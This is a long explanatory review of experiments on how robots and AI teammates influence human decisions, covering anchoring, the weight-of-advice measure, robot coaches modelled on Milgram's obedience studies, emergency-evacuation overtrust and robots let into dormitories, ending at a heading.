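# How AI and robot teammates influence human decisions: experiments on compliance, anchoring and unnoticed persuasion

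## What it means to be influenced by a machine, and how it is measured

An AI teammate is a program or robot that works on a task alongside a person and gives suggestions, feedback or requests, while the person can still decide. Examples include a chatbot that helps an analyst choose a statistical method and a robot that coaches a trainee through an exercise. Psychologists and researchers in human-robot interaction run experiments on how far such machines change what people do. Many of their methods come from older work on how people influence each other, such as Solomon Asch's studies of group pressure and Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter urged volunteers to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks. The findings matter for training, health care, search and rescue and the military, where Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority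 in Human-Robot Teaming*, expect robots to hold some delegated authority. A robot might decide whether a trainee has passed or when a patient gets medication.

The word "influence" covers several different things, and an experiment on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

### The terms

Compliance means doing what another party asks while free to refuse. It doesn't require a change of mind. For example, an employee may stay an extra half hour because a colleague asks her to, while still thinking the work could have waited until morning.

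Conformity means changing one's answer to match others' answers without being asked to. For example, a member of a quiz team is fairly sure that the answer is Lima, but writes down Quito after hearing three friends say it. He may have done so because three people are more likely to be right than one, or because he did not want to be the only one who disagreed. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) call the first motive informational and the second normative in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*. How much the normative motive applies with a machine is an open question, because people may not care about fitting in with one.

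Advice-taking means revising a judgment in light of someone else's view on the same question. For example, a car owner who expects a repair to cost £200 might set aside £330 after her mechanic says £400.

Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a value or option seen first. For example, a buyer who has seen an asking price of £400,000 for a house tends to value it more highly than a buyer who has seen £340,000. An asking price does tell the buyer something about the house, though, whereas anchoring in the strict sense happens even when the first value carries no information. Such a value takes some contrivance to produce.

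Overreliance means following a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The term implies a mistake, so it applies only where there is a right answer. If a statistician could defend either of two methods and uses the one her software proposes, the software may well have influenced her, but nobody can show that she relied on it too much.

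### The wheel of fortune

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that a number can anchor people's estimates even when it carries no information. They asked people to estimate various percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

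A gap of 55 points on the wheel thus opened a gap of 20 points between the medians, a little over a third. (The wheel was probably less random than it looked. Yocco (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, writes that it was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. This makes no difference to the argument, since neither number had anything to do with the United Nations.)

Anchoring does not require a second party. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time and extrapolated too little. Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring in general as this kind of insufficient adjustment. Röseler,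 Incerti and colleagues dispute that explanation in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, where they report no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor. They still take the bias itself as established.

### A suggestion is usually worth something

The wheel's number is uninformative and should be ignored, but a machine's suggestion usually carries some information, so moving towards it may be reasonable.

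When a person has no reason to think an adviser is better or worse than she is, moving halfway toward the adviser's estimate is a sound policy, because the error of the average can never exceed the average of the two errors. Suppose the true value is 50, she guesses 40 and the adviser says 56. Their errors are 10 and 6, but the average of the guesses is 48, which is off by only 2 because the errors partly cancel. If the adviser instead says 44, both guesses are too low, and the average of 42 is off by 8, midway between their errors of 10 and 6. With a much better adviser, she should move more than halfway.

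People mostly do not go that far. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved on average 39% of the way to the advice. They moved 48% of the way when the adviser's description suggested high quality, and 32% when it suggested low quality. These figures suggest that people typically give advice too little weight. The true average may be somewhat lower, since there were signs that studies with small effects had gone unpublished.

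But 39% is close to the shift of about a third that the wheel produced, so the size of a shift does not show whether it was sensible. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because nobody in the wheel experiment gave a first estimate.

Two sets of experiments tried to separate sensible use of advice from involuntary influence. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. Over four experiments, people gave the anchors less weight than the advice, so they noticed the difference, but the anchors still shifted their final judgments systematically. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a human or a computer. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, told people that the advice was useless. People still moved towards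 it, even after the researchers had allowed for any deliberate use of it, and the involuntary part of the movement was no smaller when the advice was bad.

A person who partly follows a machine's suggestion is probably both weighing it as evidence and drifting towards it just because it is there. How much of ordinary AI-assisted work involves this drift is contested. Yocco treats every recommendation that appears before users have formed their own view as an anchor, like the number on the wheel.

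### Weight of advice

The figure of 39% is an average of a quantity that researchers call the weight of advice. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), it is the most common measure of advice-taking. A participant estimates some number, sees an adviser's estimate of the same number, and then gives a final answer. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

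weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and gives a final answer of 47, she has moved 7 of the 20 points between her guess and the advice, so the weight is 7/20 = 0.35. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it completely. Zonca and colleagues call this ratio "influence".

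This weight is popular because it is easy to compute and comparable across tasks, but it has two problems. The first is that it can be negative. Someone who guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and then moves away from it to 36 gets a weight of −0.2. Researchers commonly record such cases as zero, which pushes averages upwards, according to the 2022 meta-analysis. The second is that the weight becomes erratic when the advice is very close to the first guess. With a guess of 40 and advice of 41, a final answer of 43 gives a weight of 3. Zonca and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both problems. Participants judged lengths on a touch screen and had to place their final answer between their own mark and their partner's. When the two marks would have been within half a centimetre of each other, the software redrew the partner's mark in half of the cases.

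The ratio also doesn't show whether the advice helped. In the example, the move from 40 to 47 gives a weight of 0.35 whatever the right answer is. If the right answer is 55, the move cuts the error from 15 to 8, but if it is 42, the move raises the error from 2 to 5.

The weight also does not show why someone moved towards the advice. People in the experiments by Schultze and colleagues moved towards advice that they had every reason to distrust, so a weight above zero does not prove trust. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* recommends the weight as a behavioural measure of trust, and it does give more detail than a yes-or-no answer to whether somebody trusts a machine.

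### What would have happened anyway

A more basic difficulty is that people change their answers even when no one influences them, and these changes can be mistaken for influence. An extreme performance, for example, is partly luck, good or bad, so the next attempt tends to be closer to the person's average whatever anyone does in between. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. Tversky and Kahneman's article describes flight instructors who mistook it for the effect of their feedback. Trainees they praised for an exceptionally smooth landing usually did worse the next time, and trainees they berated for a rough one usually improved, so the instructors concluded that criticism works and praise backfires.

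Extreme guesses can also move toward the average on a second try without any advice. Someone who answers 5 to a question that most people answer with about 35 may well answer 15 the second time. If an adviser's figure of 35 appears between the two tries but has no effect, the formula still gives it a weight of 10/30, or 0.33.

To measure the effect of advice, an experiment needs a second group that answers twice and sees no advice in between. If the experimenter assigns people to the groups at random, the groups will be alike on average in skill, confidence and how far off their first guesses are. A difference in their final answers that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the advice. Without this comparison, the experimenter knows only that people changed their answers after seeing the machine's.

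The same reasoning applies when people choose between options and there is no distance to measure. The agreement rate, the share of people who pick what the machine recommends, is nearly useless on its own. An analyst and a program may agree on nine cases out of ten because the analyst gives in every time, or because both can read the same data. The machine's influence is the agreement rate with the machine minus the rate without it. If 65 people out of 100 choose option A when the machine recommends it, and 50 out of 100 choose it when they work alone, the machine accounts for 15 percentage points. Yocco proposes a related test for software designers, in which one group sees the AI's recommendation from the start and another sees it only after making an initial estimate. Since both groups eventually see the recommendation, comparing their final decisions measures the effect of the order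 but not the effect of having the machine at all.

Researchers can also keep the machine in every session and randomise its opinion, as Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin did with an AI agent that assisted professional analysts. A coin flip decides whether the machine favours A or B. If 60 people out of 100 choose A when the machine favours A, and 45 out of 100 choose A when it favours B, its opinion has shifted the choice by 15 percentage points. This method works even for judgment calls with no right answer.

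The coin flip also means that the machine's preference carries no information about which option is better. The participants do not know that, and the machine may still offer sound arguments for the side it was assigned. A shift of 15 points therefore proves that the machine's opinion caused some of the choices, but it does not show whether people drifted towards that opinion or weighed it in good faith. It also does not show what they would have chosen alone. Perhaps 58 of them would have chosen A, in which case nearly all of the machine's influence occurred when it argued for B.

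Zonca and colleagues told 25 people that their partner was another participant, 25 that it was a humanoid robot and 25 that it was a computer, but the same algorithm produced the partner's answers in all three groups. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from what people believed about their partner. This inference is a little weaker than it looks, because the data came from two earlier studies, one with human partners and one with a robot, so people were not all randomly assigned to the three groups in a single experiment. The researchers could check only that the groups were about equally accurate when working alone, which they were.

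Compliance can be measured by time when a machine makes a request and the person may have no earlier answer to revise. Haring and colleagues let people practise a tedious task until they felt ready to move on. The first four times someone asked to move on, a coach urged them to continue; the fifth request ended the practice. Compliance time is the number of seconds between the first request and the fifth. A person who first asks after ten minutes and asks for the fifth time after sixteen has complied for six minutes, while someone who asks five times in a row has hardly complied at all. The measure leaves out the practice people did of their own accord before the first request, but it doesn't show what they would have done next if the coach had kept quiet. They might have asked again at once or practised a little longer. The experiment compared robot coaches with a human coach and had no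 group without one, so it can show which coach kept people at the task longer, but not how many of those minutes any coach added.

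## The robot vacuum that asked people to keep practising

Haring and colleagues tested whether people would keep practising a dull task because a robot urged them to, and whether the robot's appearance mattered. One of their robots was a disguised Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner. They adapted its requests from Milgram's obedience experiments. Their work followed up studies at the University of Manitoba in which a small robot told people to keep renaming computer files.

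In Milgram's experiments, volunteers were told to give an unseen man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly, but the man was an actor and received no shocks. Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* recounts the best-known result, in which 65% of volunteers continued to the highest setting. The later robot studies borrowed Milgram's method of answering each attempt to stop with a firmer request, but they gave people a boring task instead of a cruel one.

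### Renaming files for a small robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues asked participants to change file name endings from .jpg to .png for 80 minutes, supposedly to supply examples for a machine-learning system. Participants heard twice and read once that they could leave as soon as they felt they had given enough data. Half of them had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as the experimenter, and the other half had a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a childlike voice.

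James Young and Derek Cormier, who worked on the study, list the requests in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). When participants tried to quit, the experimenter first said, "Please continue. We need more data." If they insisted, the experimenter said that there wasn't enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it. If they still refused, the session ended. If they gave in but later tried to quit again, the experimenter started again from the first request.

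When the experimenter was human, 86% of participants stayed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% when it was a robot. That gap of 40 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Aye, robot* (2014), an article from the university's news service, UM Today, that people obey robots as predictably as they obey humans. The researchers were surprised that the robot's figure was so high, since they had expected people to ignore it. Instead, participants argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and many then carried on. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken but had obeyed it anyway.

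According to Vice, 76% of participants considered the robot a legitimate authority, though they found it hard to say why. When the robot said it was notifying the lead researcher that the experiment was over, one participant begged it not to and apologised. That participant may have been more worried about the lead researcher than about the robot. Cormier and his co-authors recognised this problem, suggesting in a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* that people may shift the authority from the robot to a person.

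The researchers used a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous. An operator in the next room chose the robot's words and gestures, partly from a prepared set and partly on the spot, while a blinking light on its chest covered the delay. Some participants realised this, and to the extent that they did, they were obeying a person who spoke through a robot.

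Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, ran a series of such experiments with a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. Again, about half of the participants continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and they suspected that its authority mattered more. A later experiment gives reason to doubt this. In the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, a humanoid robot had more influence as a peer than when it was in charge.

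### A coach called Alex

Haring and colleagues controlled their robots with a program instead of a hidden operator. The program reacted to events in the task, such as a participant submitting an answer, and the robots spoke only scripted lines.

Participants searched for hostile vehicles in blurry radar images of terrain and buildings. The four types of hostile vehicle looked much like the harmless ones around them. Each image held between zero and four targets. Participants clicked where they thought they saw one and submitted the image, and a coach told them how many they had got right. The screen then showed where the targets had been.

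The experimenter told participants to practise until they felt ready to take a test. To pass, they would need 850 points, calculated by a complicated formula from hits, misses, false alarms and speed. After every 25 practice images they saw a summary score, which was always slightly above 850. In fact there was no test, and the scores were fabricated, with everyone seeing the same sequence regardless of performance.

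Every coach introduced itself as "Alex". In the first study, Alex was a woman, a Nao or the Roomba. The woman was Kelly Satterfield, one of the paper's authors. She followed the same script as the robots and, like them, did not respond to questions outside it. Both robots spoke with the same synthetic voice. After each image, the Nao turned its head to the screen and back, and the Roomba swivelled to point its camera at the screen, then swivelled back.

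Haring and colleagues chose the Roomba because it broadly resembled the plain, functional robots that the American military uses. To keep participants from thinking of a vacuum cleaner, they covered its controls with a 3D-printed shell and attached a webcam to its top. On a human-likeness scale from 0 to 100, based on features such as faces, arms and skin, they estimated the modified Roomba at 0.37, compared with the Nao's score of about 46.

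A button labelled "Advance to Testing" was always on the screen. The first time a participant asked to advance, the coach said "Please continue with practice." The second time, it said his performance could be improved and he should continue. The third time, it called his performance adequate but still told him to continue. The fourth time, it said his performance was sufficient, but that it was "absolutely essential" to go on practising. The coach gave everyone these replies in the same order, regardless of how they were doing. At the fifth request, the practice ended and the experimenter came back.

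The experimenter left the room at the start and secretly watched over a webcam. The participants seem to have believed they were alone with the robot coach, because some of them talked back to it, occasionally in strong language.

### How long people stayed

For the first study the researchers recruited 74 people on a university campus, paid them $30 each and analysed the data from 60. The second study took place at the US Air Force Academy with 91 cadets. It added a fourth coach, a humanoid robot called Baxter about six feet tall, because the smaller robots might have been too cute to make people obey. Compliance time, as before, runs from the first request to advance until the fifth.

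| Coach | Civilians: mean compliance time | Civilians: images inspected in that time | Cadets: mean compliance time | Cadets: images inspected in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,292 s | 86 | 1,656 s | 121 |
| Nao | 574 s | 28 | 527 s | 29 |
| Roomba | 588 s | 32 | 685 s | 42 |
| Baxter | not used | not used | 469 s | 33 |

After first asking a robot coach to let them move on, people kept practising for about ten minutes. With a human coach, they kept going for more than twice as long in the first study and about three times as long in the second. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

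These differences also appeared only once the urging began. In the first study, participants with different coaches behaved alike up to their first request, which came on average after about nine minutes and 23 images, when they had found 79% of the targets. So the human coach's effect was not simply due to having keener participants.

In the first study, people practised for an average of roughly two and a half more minutes after each of a robot's four requests to continue, and almost five and a half minutes after each of the human coach's. The "up to 11 min" of compliance with a robot reported in the paper's abstract is the average for the cadets with the Roomba, so some individuals must have stayed longer.

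Two of the 20 civilians coached by the Roomba had a compliance time of zero, meaning they did not stay at all. One had the robot in the room and the other saw it on a screen.

These averages probably leave out some of the most obedient people. The researchers excluded seven participants in the first study who did not finish within the hour. A person who keeps doing what the coach asks is more likely to run out of time than one who presses the button five times in a row. If most of the seven had the human coach, which seems likely given how long people stayed with her, the true gap between human and robot is wider than in the table. The researchers also excluded five people who knew about Milgram's research, and had a better reason to do so, because those people might have guessed the experiment's purpose.

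### What the robot looked like

The human-likeness of the robots made no clear difference in either study. If anything, the Roomba did slightly better than the robots with heads and arms, and the six-foot Baxter did worst. But these comparisons are much less certain than the one between humans and robots. Only 20 civilians had each coach, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the Roomba's true average in the first study could have been anywhere from four and a half minutes below the Nao's to nearly five minutes above it. The averages were about ten minutes, so human-likeness could still have had quite a large effect in either direction.

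Haring and colleagues did not ask participants how human the robots seemed, either. They acknowledge that the Roomba's camera may have looked like an eye and that its turns may have seemed intentional. All the robots also had the same voice and behaved similarly. It is more accurate to say that a Nao's body added little to a talking coach than that people would take orders from any vacuum cleaner.

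Other experiments have had mixed results on whether a robot's human-likeness affects compliance. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one in which people obeyed a robot security guard more often if they perceived it as more human-like, and four that varied robots' human-likeness and found no significant effect on compliance.

The first study also tested embodiment, meaning whether the coach was physically present or seen only on a screen. For half of the participants, the coach sat beside them. The others saw it on a monitor, by live video from an adjacent room. People complied for 936 seconds on average with a coach in the room and for 700 seconds with one on the screen. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for how long each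 person had practised before the first request, and there was no clear difference in the number of images people inspected. Physical presence may well matter, but this is weak evidence for it. The second study did not test it again, because every coach was in the room.

### Cadets and personalities

Haring and colleagues thought cadets, who have been through boot camp and live under a chain of command, might be more obedient than civilian students. They concluded that cadets are probably no more compliant with a robot than civilians. The averages for the robot coaches were almost the same, at 581 seconds for civilians and 561 for cadets.

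The human coach, however, kept the cadets practising for about six minutes longer than the civilians. The cadets' coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the participants in that study were in their first year. Perhaps they were deferring to a senior colleague, in which case military training did make them more compliant, but only towards a person. Nobody can tell from these data whether this is so, because the two studies used different women as coaches and half of the civilians had seen their coach only on a screen.

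The researchers also gave everyone a personality questionnaire. Their tables show that in the first study, more conscientious people complied with robots for longer (a correlation of 0.37), while the correlation for neuroticism was close to zero and slightly negative. In the second, the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.03. There was a faint sign that extraverts complied less, but it was not statistically significant. In the general discussion, the researchers incorrectly write that neuroticism went with greater compliance in the first study and conscientiousness with less compliance in the second.

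The tables are the better guide, and they give little reason to think that any personality type is more likely to obey robots. Each study tested 20 correlations, between five traits and four measures of behaviour, so about one would look significant by chance even if personality had no effect. The link with conscientiousness might have been more than chance, but it did not appear in the larger study.

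### Why they stayed

There are several reasons to be careful with the simplest reading of the experiment, which is that people who wanted to stop kept going for ten minutes because a robot told them to.

The most serious limitation is that the study had no group without a coach, so it is unclear how much of the ten minutes was due to the robots. Haring and colleagues suggest running the task without a coach in future, though they note that the experimenter would still exert some pressure.

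Participants were under that pressure throughout, because they were in a laboratory and the experimenter had introduced the coach and said it was there to help them learn. So they may have been obeying the experimenter rather than the robot. That could explain most of the time they gave to the robots, but not why they stayed so much longer with the human coach, whom the experimenter also introduced.

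Some of them may also have thought the coach was right. Earlier research with this task found that people needed several hundred images to master it, and these participants were asking to leave after about 23, so more practice was sensible advice. The summary score suggested otherwise, but it appeared only after 25 images, so some people must have made their first request before they had seen one. To them, "your performance could be improved" was believable, and they may have gone back to work partly because they accepted the advice, not just because they gave in.

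This explanation fits the later requests less well. By the third, the coach conceded that the participant's performance was adequate, and by the fourth that it was sufficient. Anyone who carried on after that had been given no reason to except that continuing was essential. The paper reports only the total practice time, not how it was divided between the four requests, so it doesn't show how much of that time came after the coach had stopped giving reasons.

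Several participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback had not helped them much. Haring and colleagues think this may have reduced the robots' authority, because people tend to be less forgiving of imperfect machines than of imperfect people. The complaints also count against the idea that everyone stayed because they valued the coach's opinion. But only some participants complained, and the paper does not link their complaints to how long they stayed.

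Participants found about the same proportion of targets with every coach, so those with a robot were no more careless than those with a human. The extra practice may have done little good, since people with a human coach got through nearly three times as many images as the others after the first request but were no more accurate over that period. There was no test, so the experiment can't show whether anyone benefited from listening to the coach.

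The results are evidence of compliance, not anchoring, because the coach made requests and never suggested an answer. They also don't show overreliance, because there was no correct moment to stop practising.

### A table on wheels with a long questionnaire

In Haring and colleagues' experiment, the robot spoke, had an official role and kept repeating its request. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, used a robotic service table on wheels that had no face, arms or voice and made its request once, in writing. They built it from stacking modules so that they could change only its height, which was 95 centimetres in the short version and 132 in the tall one.

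The 44 participants, all students, came to do a ten-minute task on a laptop. Afterwards, the researcher announced that the experiment was over and left to see about their course credits. The robot then rolled in and stopped a little over a metre from the participant's armchair. A tablet on top displayed an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. After every 25 questions, participants could submit their answers and quit. The robot was another Wizard-of-Oz machine, which a researcher watched through a camera and drove with a PlayStation controller.

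Of the 44 students, 32 picked up the tablet. The robot's height made little difference to how many accepted the invitation, with 17 of 22 doing so for the short robot and 15 of 22 for the tall one. But students who met the short robot answered 133 questions on average, compared with 81 for those who met the tall one. With other people, by contrast, we tend to comply more with someone tall.

The students also reported less discomfort with the short robot (1.9 on a nine-point scale, against 2.7) and were more likely to describe it positively. Faber and colleagues suggest that people do more for a robot they find pleasant, whereas with other people power is what counts. None of the students mentioned the robot's height as a reason. They said they had wanted to help or had been curious, and those who stopped early said they had to study or had had enough.

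The difference in the number of questions answered is large but uncertain. It is right at the 5% threshold (p = 0.05) after adjusting for participants' height and age, and with only 22 people in each group, a few who answered all 300 questions could change the average a lot. Still, the difference is consistent with Baxter's poor results among the cadets. Those results alone were weak evidence about size, because Baxter differed from the smaller robots in many other ways.

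Faber and colleagues did not include a group that found the same tablet lying on a table, so their experiment has the same gap as Haring and colleagues'. It shows that a short robot got more answers than a tall one, but not that either got more than a plain written request would have. The students had also come to a robotics laboratory to take part in research, and they were still waiting for their credits. People approached in a café by an unfamiliar robot with 300 questions might have answered fewer of them.

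### Tidying up for the Roomba

Ordinary Roombas change what people do without asking for anything. Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007), in *My Roomba Is Rambo*, interviewed 30 owners, 18 by telephone and 12 by email. Three said they now tended to pick things up off the floor because small objects could damage the robot. One father said, "I think its kind of forcing us to be neater people." He reported that his children put their toys away before bed without being told, because they knew the Roomba would clean early in the morning.

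Sung and colleagues recruited the owners from an online forum for Roomba enthusiasts and looked for people who had already written about their attachment to the robot, so these were not typical customers. Many were fond of their machines. They felt sorry for a Roomba that got stuck and went to rescue it. Eighteen owners thought their Roomba had intentions, feelings or a character of its own, and three listed it as a member of the family when the researchers asked who lived in the house.

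An earlier study by Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo avoided this problem by giving Roombas to households. Sung and colleagues report that it also found changes in how families cleaned and arranged their homes, and that people gave the robots names and personalities. Any new vacuum cleaner might prompt a family to clean more for a while, but Live Science's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life* reports that Forlizzi also compared how a Roomba and an ordinary stick vacuum affected families.

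The tidying hardly counts as compliance, because nobody asked for it. A child who clears away toy bricks so the Roomba can get past is adapting to how the machine works, much as people rinse their plates for a dishwasher. Affection for the Roomba may make the chore more pleasant, but the bricks would need clearing anyway because they would jam the brushes.

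## Following robots that make mistakes

The disguised Roomba and the other coaches worked as intended, so people never saw them fail. People sometimes stop following a robot after they see it fail, but in two well-known experiments they saw a robot make errors and followed its instructions anyway.

### Smoke in the corridor

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire. Volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a meeting room. The robot navigated well for half of them. With the other half, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice before finding the right one.

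Each participant then shut the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards a rear exit the participant had never seen. Paul Robinette said in an interview carried by WUSF radio (2016) that this exit had no exit sign, while the door through which people had entered had one.

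All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost. The researchers had expected those 13 to ignore it.

The earlier errors may still have made a difference. With only 13 people, a true refusal rate as high as 20% could produce no refusals.

It's also debatable whether following the robot was a mistake. It was pointing to an exit, and the corridor people had come along was full of smoke, so someone who had never met the robot might have tried the back door too. The robot probably changed where people went, since people in evacuations sometimes pass nearby emergency exits to reach a familiar entrance, according to the institute's article. But the experiment had no comparison group that faced the smoke without a robot, so it can't show how many people the robot diverted. The main result is good evidence of compliance but weaker evidence of the "overtrust" in the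 paper's title.

### Which errors put people off

The researchers also tested worse failures. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another variant, the robot made its mistake during the emergency, pointing to a dark room blocked by furniture.

Some people now stopped following. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. If the 42 are the original 26 plus everyone in the later variants, then 11 of 16 people followed in those variants. (The institute's article quotes Robinette as saying that "all of the volunteers" followed, which fits the 26 but not the 42.)

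The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that only errors during the emergency convinced anyone not to follow the robot. Even then, some people headed for the dark room. This was overreliance, because the robot was plainly wrong, but the evidence comes from only a few people.

People were much less forgiving of a robot's mistakes on a computer screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to escape from a virtual office maze under time pressure. Each person played two rounds and chose before each whether to have a robot guide. A good robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds. One bad robot took 90 seconds, and another went to a corner with no exit and stopped. Self-reported trust dropped by 53% when the robot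 performed poorly, and it correlated strongly with whether people chose to use the robot (0.745).

The way the two experiments presented the choice may explain much of the difference. In the maze, the researchers asked people before the round whether they wanted the robot. In the building, an alarm was sounding, the robot was already pointing, and nobody mentioned another way out. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, warn that an onlooker may see trust in a decision that someone made because there seemed to be no alternative. The maze players were also in no physical danger, though the people in the building may have suspected that they weren't either.

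The maze experiment used only errors that people could recognise. In pilot tests, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others didn't realise that a robot had failed when it repeatedly drove into a wall. The researchers dropped these failures, so the 53% applies only to obvious ones. A robot whose mistakes are harder to spot would presumably lose less trust.

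Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an emergency in which a robot directed people one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. The experiment in the smoke-filled corridor had no crowd for people to follow instead.

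### Orange juice on a plant

In the maze experiment, people who lost trust in the robot mostly stopped using it. In the home experiment, people thought less of a faulty robot but complied with it about as often as with a working one.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, had people spend time with a home companion robot that made several unusual requests. The robot worked correctly for some participants and malfunctioned for others. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, describe these malfunctions as bad navigation and faulty spoken replies. They also report that 27 of the 40 participants in the 2015 study poured orange juice on a plant when the robot asked them to, and that nobody gave the robot's authority as a reason.

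Participants noticed the malfunctions and judged the faulty robot less reliable and trustworthy, but this did not seem to affect their compliance much. Their compliance did depend on the request, for example on whether they could undo its effects. With only 40 people divided between two versions of the robot, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in compliance.

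People can do as a robot asks without believing that it knows best. If a robot asks a guest to water a plant with orange juice, the guest may think the robot is confused but do it anyway because that is easier than arguing. A questionnaire about trust would then poorly predict what the guest will do.

### Robots that people turned away

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested people who, unlike those in the experiments above, had not agreed to take part. On evenings in March 2016, the researchers parked a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, and it asked passers-by, "Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them inside. Less than a week before the study began, all students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

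In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies, displayed the logo of a fictional delivery company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. In others it stood inside and asked to be let out.

| What the robot did | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Asked to enter, with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |
| Asked to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |

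Most people on their own refused to let the plain robot in, but most groups let it in, and so did most individuals when it carried cookies. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Booth and colleagues also write that individuals were "as likely" to let the robot out as in. That claim is too strong, because 40% let it out and 19% let it in, and the samples were too small to show whether the rates really differ.

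The cookies gave the robot an obvious purpose. Many people who met the plain robot called the situation weird and said they couldn't tell what the robot was for, but nobody who met the delivery robot gave this as a reason for their decision. The words on the guide robot's side may have had a similar effect in the staged fire. Booth and colleagues report that several people there said they followed it because of its lit-up sign.

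Booth and colleagues count every admission as overtrust, but some students may have let the robot in out of politeness, and one said she did so only to share the video on Snapchat. The researchers cite a report in which human undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. No human stranger asked to enter the dormitories, so the experiment can't show whether students trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a person.

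In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they helped it anyway. The count includes people who raised the idea only afterwards, when an interviewer asked what had worried them, so some of them may not have thought of a bomb while they were holding the door.

In 2022, Washburn and colleagues tested how far students would comply with a robot in a university library. They asked students to help test a delivery robot's navigation by following it to three stops and leaving a package at each. At the second stop, the robot halted outside a common room that looked private. When the packages had no labels, nine of 11 students on their own left theirs on the floor outside, while both groups went in. When the packages had names on them, five of seven students on their own went in. The samples were tiny, but the results fit those from the dormitory,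 where people also complied more often when they were in a group or could tell what the robot was there to do.

The third stop was a pair of doors marked "Emergency Exit Only. Alarm Will Sound." Nobody opened them in any of the 14 trials. Some participants stood there with the robot for a full minute, unsure what they were supposed to do.

Washburn and colleagues conclude that people did not overtrust the robot, but their evidence that people would have refused to open the emergency doors is weak. The doors stayed shut mostly because people did not know they were supposed to open them. The robot only beeped, as it had at the other stops, and one participant put the package on the ground because "an Amazon delivery driver wouldn't open someone's door." In a separate trial at an ordinary door, people did not understand that they should open it until the robot said, "please open the door for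 me."

For three participants, the robot nudged the emergency doors. All three thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to the start to report that it was running into a door. They recognised the fault, unlike those in the maze pilot who watched a robot hit a wall. But nobody opened the doors when the robot behaved normally either, so the nudge could not have reduced compliance. The result therefore doesn't support Washburn and colleagues' conclusion that a sufficiently obvious fault deters people.

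### Agreeing to take part

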